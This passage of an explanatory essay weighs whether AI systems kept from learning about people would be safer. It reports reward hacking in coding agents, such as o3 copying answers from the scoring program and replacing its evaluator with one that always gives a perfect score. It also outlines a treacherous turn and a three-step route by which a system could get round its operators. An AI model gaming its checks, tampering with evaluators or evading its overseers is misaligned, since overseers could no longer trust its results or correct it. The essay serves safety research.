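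The labels open the other route, because a system that starts without a human model can build one from the answers people give. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* explains that an honest system has to specify a translation between its own picture of the world and the human one, while a system that predicts people has to specify the human picture itself. The human picture may well take fewer bits to specify. People presumably arrived at it by looking for simple ideas that predict what they see, so a search for simple explanations should find something similar. Nothing comparable makes the translation simple. Both pictures also describe the same world, so a system that knows the world well can guess much of the human one. For instance, a system that tracks individual bacteria might need only a few labelled cases to work out that people count very different infections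 as "being sick".

The table adds some invented figures to Christiano's to show when isolation would help.

| | Extra bits to answer honestly | Extra bits to predict people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The system already has a human model | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| It has none, but the labels make one easy to build | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| It has none, and one is hard to build | 10,000 | 50,000 |

Isolation changes the outcome only in the last row. Christiano thought that predicting people could easily remain the simpler option, but he called his argument shaky. He also acknowledged that hiding information would defeat the specific reasons he gave for thinking the problem was hard, but he still doubted it was a good solution.

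An early experiment suggests that a system needs to know very little about someone to fool them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover in front of it, so that a human observer thought it had succeeded. The claw's controller had no knowledge of people, but training on the observer's judgements was enough for it to find this trick by chance.

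Strict isolation therefore means giving up both people's writing and their answers as training data. But developers then cannot train the honest reporter they hoped to question, and will have to judge the designs without its help.

### Hidden facts and secret keys

Keeping a system ignorant also becomes a weaker safeguard as the system improves. Christiano compared hiding information to security through obscurity, and worried that a fixed set of hidden facts would have to withstand an increasingly sophisticated system. He contrasted this with hiding a secret key, which can give the defender a lasting advantage.

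Each bit added to a random key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. An attacker whose computer becomes 1,000 times faster can break keys only about 10 bits longer, so the defender can easily stay ahead. Facts about people don't offer this protection, because knowing some of them makes others easier to guess. A system that once needed 10,000 hints to work out what an inspector overlooks might later need only 100. Nobody can change the inspectors' psychology, either, the way a defender can replace a stolen key.

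As a safeguard, Christiano hoped developers could have other AI systems take part in the training, so that the process becomes more complicated as the systems improve. In a comment on *A problem and three ideas*, he reasons that a system cannot predict itself very well. If copies of it help people label answers, predicting the labels is a bit like beating those copies at a game, which may be harder than answering honestly.

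He was less hopeful about a related idea, in which AI assistants gather better evidence for the people who answer the questions. He suspected a system could circumvent this approach by using itself as a model of the assistants. Both ideas rely on human labels, so they are alternatives to isolation and would not strengthen it.

### When the checker is a program

If people cannot score a system's work during training, something else must. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some methods built around human feedback might still work if "a purely algorithmic, independent system" provided the feedback instead. For the transit system, this could be a program that simulates thousands of days of traffic on each proposed network.

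But a system can also overfit to a program, without needing a human model. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Rogero describes a game-playing system that drove a boat in circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Another system, trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans, learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

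Most of the recent evidence comes from programming, where automated tests provide the score. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested o3 on two collections of tasks. RE-Bench covers AI research engineering, and HCAST covers a wider range of software work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the results, and the fuller version of the post gives these counts:

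| Tasks | Runs with reward hacking | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a script that trains a model | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Build a program that solves coding contest problems | 12 | 28 | 42.9% |
| Write fast code for a graphics chip | 6 | 24 | 25.0% |
| All RE-Bench tasks | 39 | 128 | 30.4% |
| All HCAST tasks | 8 | 1,087 | 0.7% |

In one run of the graphics chip task, o3's code searched the scoring program for the correct answer, which the program had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled a step the program needed to measure the running time, so the code appeared almost infinitely fast.

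METR suggests that o3 hacked RE-Bench tasks more often partly because it could read the whole scoring function there. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. METR reviewed suspicious runs by hand and says it may have missed some cases.

Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR ran the training script task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to hack it. The rate was 80 per cent both with the original prompt and when METR added "Please do not cheat". It was 95 per cent when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended, and 70 per cent when the prompt said that researchers would use the script to combat Alzheimer's disease. With so few runs, chance could explain most of these differences.

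A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, found hacking in 10 out of 10 runs, as judged by a language model. Clarifying the instructions did not help, but a "more situational instruction" reduced the count to 3 out of 10.

METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Its human model was good enough for it to recognise the cheating, but this did not prevent it from cheating. An isolated system could not even recognise that its solution was not what people wanted.

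### Reward hacking since 2025

*SpecBench* (2026) is the newer study closest to the transit example. It gives coding agents (AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision) 30 large tasks, from reading a data format to building an operating system kernel. The agents can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests can combine those features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests cover three kinds of operation separately, and the hidden tests may use all three in one query.

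The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grew as tasks became more complex. Some agents wrote features that worked separately but failed together, and some stored the answers to the visible tests in a table. An isolated transit system could similarly design a network that copes with rush hour in one simulation and a broken-down train in another, but fails when a train breaks down during rush hour.

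*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program can fail hidden tests because of an honest mistake, so failure alone does not prove that a system cheated. The paper measures the share of confirmed cheating among solutions that pass the visible tests. It excludes solutions that fail them because otherwise a model too weak to pass any would appear never to cheat. Distinguishing cheating from mistakes helps explain why a system went wrong, but an audit has to deal with bad work that passes for either reason.

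Reward hacking is common even when the task is clear and possible to complete. *EvilGenie* (2025) found it in all three commercial coding agents it tested, including on problems with unambiguous instructions. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that leading models exploit the evaluation software on realistic tasks that involve making code faster.

Rogero collects higher figures from 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack about 80 per cent of the time on tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another benchmark. The reviewer judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Rogero also reports that in July OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts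 AI models, apparently to cheat on their evaluations.

It is unclear whether more capable models hack more. Rogero reports that Cursor found they generally do, except for OpenAI's models, whereas *SpecBench* found that more capable models hacked less. *EvilGenie* found a decline in hacking among Anthropic's reasoning models but could not rule out that the hacking had just moved to harder tasks.

All of these coding systems learned from human writing, so none of the studies directly tests an isolated system. An isolated system could not use some of the tricks, such as looking up a published solution. But reading an answer out of the scorer's memory requires knowledge of software, not an understanding of people, and the boat and the pneumonia detector overfit without having either. Isolation would probably not prevent this kind of overfitting.

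### Would people notice?

Overfitting to a program is still less dangerous than overfitting to people, because human inspectors remain independent of the system. Suppose again that 20 of 100 designs are good, and that the transit system has overfitted to the traffic simulator, which passes 90 per cent of good designs and 80 per cent of bad ones. Human inspectors examine the 82 designs that pass. If they still reject 90 per cent of bad designs and approve 90 per cent of good ones, they will approve about 16 good designs and 6 bad ones. An approved design has a 72 per cent chance of being good, compared with 22 per cent for a design that has only passed the simulator.

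People often notice an automated judge's quirks right away. Rogero recounts how OpenAI used a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning them. The hacks that METR found in 2025 were also fairly easy to spot, because the code usually failed in obvious ways and the model's output openly described what it was doing. An isolated system could not describe its hacks to us in this way, because it would not have learned human language.

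However, people write the simulators and may leave out the same things that inspectors overlook. Suppose half of the bad designs that get past the simulator have such faults, and inspectors approve 90 per cent of those. An approved design would then have only a 34 per cent chance of being good.

Repairing the checker can also make the remaining faults harder to find. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggests fixing the flaw in the scoring program instead. This avoids training the system directly against the monitor, but outer-loop optimisation continues because developers fix only the flaws they notice. METR adds that telling a clever solution from a hack can take specialist knowledge, even on tasks with automatic scoring, and will become harder as models improve.

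### Learning about people later

Isolation has a stronger effect on perverse use than on overfitting. As long as a system knows nothing about people, a sign error in its objective cannot make it pursue what they fear, and it has no model of their psychology to use for manipulation. It may still harm people through indifference.

Threats from outsiders would also become pointless, but Shah saw little benefit in this. He thought a system either shares people's goals and is open to threats against them, or does not share them, which is worse. Someone replied that a system could share people's goals and still handle threats badly, and that preventing such a mistake from causing a larger disaster would be useful.

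Shah's main objection is that a very capable system seeking more resources might soon learn about people anyway. He worried that it could then carry out a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to act against people successfully.

Shah mostly accepted that ignorance would prevent this in a system only somewhat more capable than people. But he found isolation much more frightening than close human supervision when training systems of unlimited capability. With supervision, developers can at least hope to teach the system to want to help. An isolated system would learn about people only after acquiring its goals, and those goals would not include human welfare.

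Isolation may make unintended goals more likely. A system that cannot learn from people how to reason has to discover how another way, which Garrabrant compared to running an evolutionary process. He acknowledged that this would be harder and that the resulting system might think in ways people find hard to understand. He considered this a different kind of risk from human modelling, so he could not say which was greater, and he thought researchers should study both.

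Garrabrant replied to the objection about later learning by saying that he did not want to keep systems isolated forever. Isolation would need to last only until a system of limited capability had done something useful enough to put people in a better position. He agreed that this postpones the problem of getting human values into the future, and Shah had no objection to that.

The length of the postponement makes a big difference. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each month that an isolated system learns enough about people to be dangerous. The chance that it has not yet done so is 78 per cent after one year but only 30 per cent after five. If the system becomes more capable during that time, the monthly risk will probably rise, for the same reason that hidden facts become easier to guess. Garrabrant's reply therefore works best for a system that developers use briefly, do not improve,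 and then switch off, and is much weaker if they keep the system running and connect it to the outside world.

### Reasoning about agents in general

A system that never learns about people might still attack them, because it could treat whoever runs its sandbox simply as an *agent*, something that chooses actions to achieve goals.

Such an attack might develop as follows:

1. The system finds that some of its outputs lead to longer runs or more computing power, and others to an early shutdown.
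2. It infers that something outside is choosing between these responses in pursuit of a goal.
3. It looks for outputs that make the outside agent respond as it wishes, or for a way to get round the agent altogether.

None of these steps requires knowledge of human emotions or habits, although a system without it would have to experiment more in step 3. But getting around its operators could mainly involve tampering with software. In one of METR's examples, o3 replaced the program evaluating it with a version that always gave a perfect score.

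Language models already reason about evaluators that are not people. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists "evaluator-aware patching" among the shortcuts coding agents take, meaning that an agent considers how the benchmark works or what hidden tests might contain when it decides on its final changes to the code. These agents learned from human writing, so it is hard to say how readily an isolated system would develop the same habit. Training against an automated checker would at least reward it, because working out what the checker tests would raise the system's score.

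Developers could try to forbid a system from reasoning about agents as well as people, but it may need to reason about agents to solve hard scientific problems. It has to decide which approaches to try and how much effort to spend on each, so it must at least reason about its own choices. Garrabrant did not know whether a system could do this without thinking of itself as an agent. He said that many safety plans are in trouble if some parts of reasoning about agents are unavoidable in any powerful system.

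The table sets out what isolation would change if it succeeded at the start of training.

| Failure | What isolation removes | What it weakens | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to human approval | Reuse of a ready-made human model to predict what inspectors will approve | Selection for designs that fool people, which now occurs only when developers reject and rebuild systems | Overfitting to automated checkers, faults that both the checkers and people overlook, and the chance to learn how people see the world from any answers they label |
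| Perverse use | Harm aimed at what people value or fear, for as long as the system stays ignorant | Manipulation, which the system would have to learn by trial and error | Harm through indifference, attacks that need only software skills or reasoning about agents, and the original dangers if the system learns about people later |

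## What a system without human models could be used for

A system that has no model of people cannot infer what they want it to do. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this and say it is less obvious how to put such a system to good use than one that learns from human preferences. Leaving out human models would make the system somewhat less useful to developers and take away some of their ways of supervising it.

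### The argument in bits

In 2019 Shah argued that because people want very specific behaviour from AI systems, a system will be less useful the less information it has about what they want.

If people would be happy with a fraction f of all possible behaviours, finding one of them takes

log₂(1/f)

bits of information. Suppose one in a million possible transit designs would suit a city. Finding one then takes about 20 bits. Each missing bit halves the chance of success, so a system with only 15 of the 20 would produce a suitable design about one time in 30.

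Perhaps 12 of these 20 bits have nothing to do with people and rule out designs in which tunnels collapse or trains collide. The other eight concern where passengers want to go and how much they would pay to get there sooner. An isolated system that modeled only the physics would produce a suitable design about once in 250 attempts. People could pick that design out themselves, so the last eight bits would never enter the system. But each further missing bit would double the number of designs they have to look through, reaching about a billion with 30 bits missing.

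Shah's argument is weakest for tasks that people can specify briefly. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a program given only those rules can work out which moves are good. In marketing, by contrast, a campaign's success depends almost entirely on facts about people.

Most tasks are more like marketing than Go, in that nobody can write down exactly what would count as success. Kumar and Garrabrant note that explicit objectives usually leave out something people care about. This is one reason developers prefer to give vaguer instructions and let the machine work out what they meant. Without human models, people would have to make each vague task precise themselves, or with help from systems that also lack human models.

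### Who could afford a less useful system

Shah also argued that isolation helps only if its developers are in a position to build less useful systems. A laboratory far ahead of its rivals might be, as might a group of laboratories that had all agreed to the same restriction. A company that sells assistants to the public probably would not be. Its customers would switch to more useful assistants with human models, and most of the AI in use would still have such models.

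Avoiding human models may make a system less useful even for tasks that people can specify well. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that developers may want to copy some aspects of human thinking that work well, and that these aspects may carry a lot of information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant wondered whether safety researchers had pushed the field towards human models. He thought AI development might have looked more like what he was advocating without those researchers. Shah replied that developers would have started using human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down a reward function. Garrabrant agreed that Shah was probably right. The commercial success since then of assistants trained on human text and feedback also supports Shah's view.

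### Could science be enough?

Garrabrant hoped that a system confined to science might be useful enough. His case combined three claims:

1. Developers can build an AGI that solves problems in a field such as physics without modelling people.
2. Such a system could be enough to make the future safe.
3. It may be safer to build than a system that models people.

He gave the second claim a small probability, but thought the combination was still likely enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about all three.

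Small disagreements about each claim can produce a large one about the plan. If someone gives each claim a 30 per cent chance, assuming the others hold, the chance that all three are true is 2.7 per cent. At 17 per cent each, it is about 0.5 per cent. Shah thought a plan based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work as Garrabrant's. If he gave the oversight plan a 50 per cent chance, he would have to give Garrabrant's less than 0.5 per cent.

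Garrabrant gave an example of how physics could make the future safe, though he called it silly. It was to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent a way to scan brains, and run an enormous number of simulated people who consult one another. A listener suggested running copies of AI safety researchers for a virtual century in a few minutes. In both cases the system supplies the technology and the values come from people, so the system never has to learn those values.

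Other listeners were doubtful. One thought that an AI unable to interact with people would be uncompetitive and could do little to help with alignment. Another pointed out that even if new technology let someone take over the world, they would still have to make AI safe afterwards. Kumar and Garrabrant had raised a similar worry in 2019, writing that giving people access to a superintelligent system that does not encode their values would not obviously lead to a future in which those values are realised.

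Garrabrant answered with a thought experiment. If the laws of physics gave unlimited computing power to anyone who cracked a certain code, a system that could only crack codes would be enough. Whether a narrow system is enough therefore depends on which technologies are possible, and he did not claim to know of a suitable one.

### Hubinger's assessment of STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses a version of this plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which help people see what a network is computing, to check that its computations never concern anything outside its sandbox.

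Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, doubts that the training objective itself is safe. A model that solved such problems as well as possible would probably have goals that put it at odds with people, for instance because more resources would help it solve more problems. He thinks developers might prevent this in practice, and that the lack of human models could make it easier to prevent, because a model that represents agents such as people may be more likely to become an agent itself.

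The sandbox rule also has a gap, because a model that reasons only about its assigned problems could still create another model that reasons about the outside world. Hubinger suggests that developers could try to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to achieve a goal, or allow only *myopic* searches. A myopic search scores an output by a fixed standard and ignores its later consequences.

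Hubinger divides usefulness into two questions. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could build the system without losing that lead. For STEM AI, this depends on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with, say, language. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system could do the work people want advanced AI to do. He considers this one of the proposal's biggest weaknesses, because so much of that work lies outside science. But he adds that cures for major illnesses or advances in nanotechnology could be worth more than anything other kinds of AI would produce. They might also give the system's owners enough of an advantage to develop other AI carefully.

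Hubinger's most serious objection to STEM AI is that it could not help to align its successors, an objection he raises to none of the other ten proposals. Aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people, which STEM AI must not do. It could therefore make powerful AI easier to build without making it any more likely to be aligned. Steering the system towards technologies such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer) might help, but Hubinger is unsure how well this would work.

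The objection may be slightly too strong, because an isolated system could do safety research that is purely mathematical, such as proving that a program meets its specification. But such proofs cannot determine what the specification should be.

### Amplification, debate and the cost of oversight

Isolation also has a safety drawback because it limits *process-level feedback*, in which humans judge how a system reached a result as well as the result itself. Iterated amplification and debate, two of the best-known safety proposals, depend on this feedback.

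In *iterated amplification*, a person answers questions with the help of a model, and developers train a new model to imitate the two together. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a person with access to model M. In the version he describes, developers train M₁ to imitate Amp(M₀), then M₂ to imitate Amp(M₁), and so on. Suppose the person has to say whether a timetable would still work if a train broke down. They might ask the model how long it takes to move a broken train and which other trains would be stuck behind it, then combine the answers. The next model learns to give the combined answer directly, so the person can use it for harder questions. At each stage, the person can also use the current model to help inspect its successor for deception.

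In *debate*, two AI systems defend different answers and attack each other's arguments before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Supporters hope that flaws are easier to expose than to hide. Shah observed that if the judge looked only at results, debate would become an ordinary two-player contest, like a program playing a board game against itself. Neither he nor Garrabrant would be excited about amplification or debate without process-level feedback.

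This feedback gives the system information about people. An experiment can settle whether a physics prediction is right, but nobody has a standard for good reasoning that is independent of people, so a system whose reasoning people judge will learn a lot about its judges. Shah guessed that such feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, though he stressed that he had made the number up. For a sales or marketing system, he thought it would add only about 1 per cent, because the task already contains so much information about people.

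This was a concession by Shah, who said that he had not previously appreciated how much process-level feedback adds.

Garrabrant thought amplification might be possible without putting much information about people into the system. The people involved could follow strict procedures for breaking problems into parts. As he understood it, the method should work almost as well if well-intentioned aliens replaced them. A listener objected that information about people would still leak through side channels, such as the characteristic mistakes made by people who solve equations all day. Garrabrant accepted this in theory, but thought developers might get something very useful out of the system before the leaks mattered.

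### How Shah and Garrabrant weigh the risks

A system trained without process-level feedback may learn to reason in ways that people cannot follow, because nobody supervises how it learns to reason. Process-level feedback provides that supervision, but it also teaches the system about its overseers, who may then struggle to tell whether its thoughts about people are honest or manipulative.

Garrabrant wavered between them. When Shah described the first as giving a system no feedback on its process, Garrabrant said it might be "obviously the larger risk", but at other points he leaned towards thinking a scientific system would be safer. He was dissatisfied with every existing plan and saw isolation as a gamble with more chance of turning out better than expected.

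Research on isolation can be justified even for someone who expects isolation to be worse than oversight. Suppose an approach based on oversight has a 40 per cent chance of ending in disaster, while the chance for isolation is equally likely to be 20 or 80 per cent. The average risk from isolation is then 50 per cent, which is worse than oversight. But if research could reveal the true figure in time, developers would choose isolation if its risk was 20 per cent and oversight if it was 80, and their average risk would fall to 30 per cent. The benefit disappears if developers have to choose before anyone can find out.

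Shah preferred to improve the path that AI development was already on. He described the choice as between an unlikely plan and a likely one that could halve the risk. After the conversation, he was a little more interested in isolation, because process-level feedback might be introducing unnecessary risks, but he still would not have put resources into isolation.

Which of them is right depends largely on how well oversight works. If overseers cannot recognise manipulation, their feedback may teach the system about the overseers without giving them much control over it.

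### Systems that learned without human text

Garrabrant's first claim, that a system can do science without human models, is the easiest to compare with what AI systems have already done. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves, with the rules but no record of human games. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on structures that biologists had determined by experiment. Biologists had chosen which proteins to study, so the data reflected human interests to some extent but contained very little about how people think.

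Shah cited AlphaFold as evidence that AI can do some superhuman scientific work without modelling people. He would have bet against this approach producing good scientific reasoning in general, because learning reasoning from people seemed much easier than discovering it from scratch.

A listener noticed that self-play had succeeded on problems that a program with unlimited computing power could solve by trying every possibility. In Go, it could play out every game. Garrabrant thought developers might extend self-play by turning scientific questions into such problems. For example, they could give a system a decent physics simulation or train it to solve differential equations. But he did not know how this would lead to a reliable brain scanner.

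Some newer methods may look closer to isolation than they are. In "zero data" reinforcement learning, a language model generates problems, often in programming, and tries to solve them while another program checks the answers. It is called "zero data" because nobody supplies problems or solutions at this stage, but the model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, and the extra training does not remove what it learned about people. To test Garrabrant's claim, researchers would have to start with an untrained network.

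### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics should suit an isolated system better than almost any other field, because a short statement can define a very hard problem. AI systems made rapid progress on such problems in 2026, but those systems were not isolated.

In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Later results had stronger checks.

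In May, an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing belief about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a plane. Mathematicians had thought that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. According to OpenAI, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. The company describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics.

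OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. An internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, produced the results. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that they include the first improvement since 1978 to the general upper bound on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. OpenAI published all ten proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean users write "sorry" to mark an unproved step, and Quartz (2026) reports that the published files contain no "sorry".

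In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post on the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. The system's success rate is therefore hard to judge, though this does not affect whether the ten proofs are correct.

The most famous result came on 8 September, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that smooth motion in three dimensions can break down under the equations that describe how fluids flow. If the proof holds up, it settles one of the problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and that further scrutiny was still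 to come. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that the Clay institute had not accepted the proof a few days after the announcement. Later in the month, the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the Lean code had compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct.

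### What a proof checker can and cannot replace

Lean comes close to the purely algorithmic source of feedback that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped could replace people. It applies the same rules to every proof, so an invalid step should fail however persuasive it looks. Knowing what mathematicians tend to overlook would not help a system get an invalid proof past Lean. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they care about and that the proof adds no unjustified assumptions, but this is much less work than checking OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript.

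If the checker does not depend on human judgement, the system that writes the proof might not need to either. The 2026 results cannot confirm this, because they came from language models that had learned from human writing, and none included a comparison with a system that had not. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the Navier–Stokes agents also drew on stored online information while they worked. The results lend some support to Shah's expectation that learning to reason from people would usually be the best approach. When he spoke in 2021, the obvious examples of superhuman AI in science were specialised systems, but by 2026 general-purpose models were solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

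Checking a proof also leaves the process that produced it unsupervised. International Business Times reports that the roughly 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem exchanged 2.7 million messages, but the Lean check covers only the final proof. The check cannot show whether the model used someone else's work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on a related problem, had put his drafts into OpenAI's Codex. In a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), he says he asked whether the model had trained on these sessions or had access to them. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. The company has since denied using his prompts or proofs in its search, according to NPR.

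A correct proof also may not teach anyone much. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper was "not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. An isolated system would know no human language, so it might produce only formal code. Developers could have a separate language model write the explanation. That explanation might mislead readers about why the proof works, but it could not make a false theorem pass the check.

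No program like Lean can certify that the technologies in Garrabrant's plan will work. Whether a brain scanner works, for example, depends on real brains as well as on the logic of its design. Developers could test the design in a simulation, which may leave out something important, and then build a prototype. They would have to rely on human judgement again to decide whether a scanned mind was a faithful copy of the original, and the isolated system could not help them with that.
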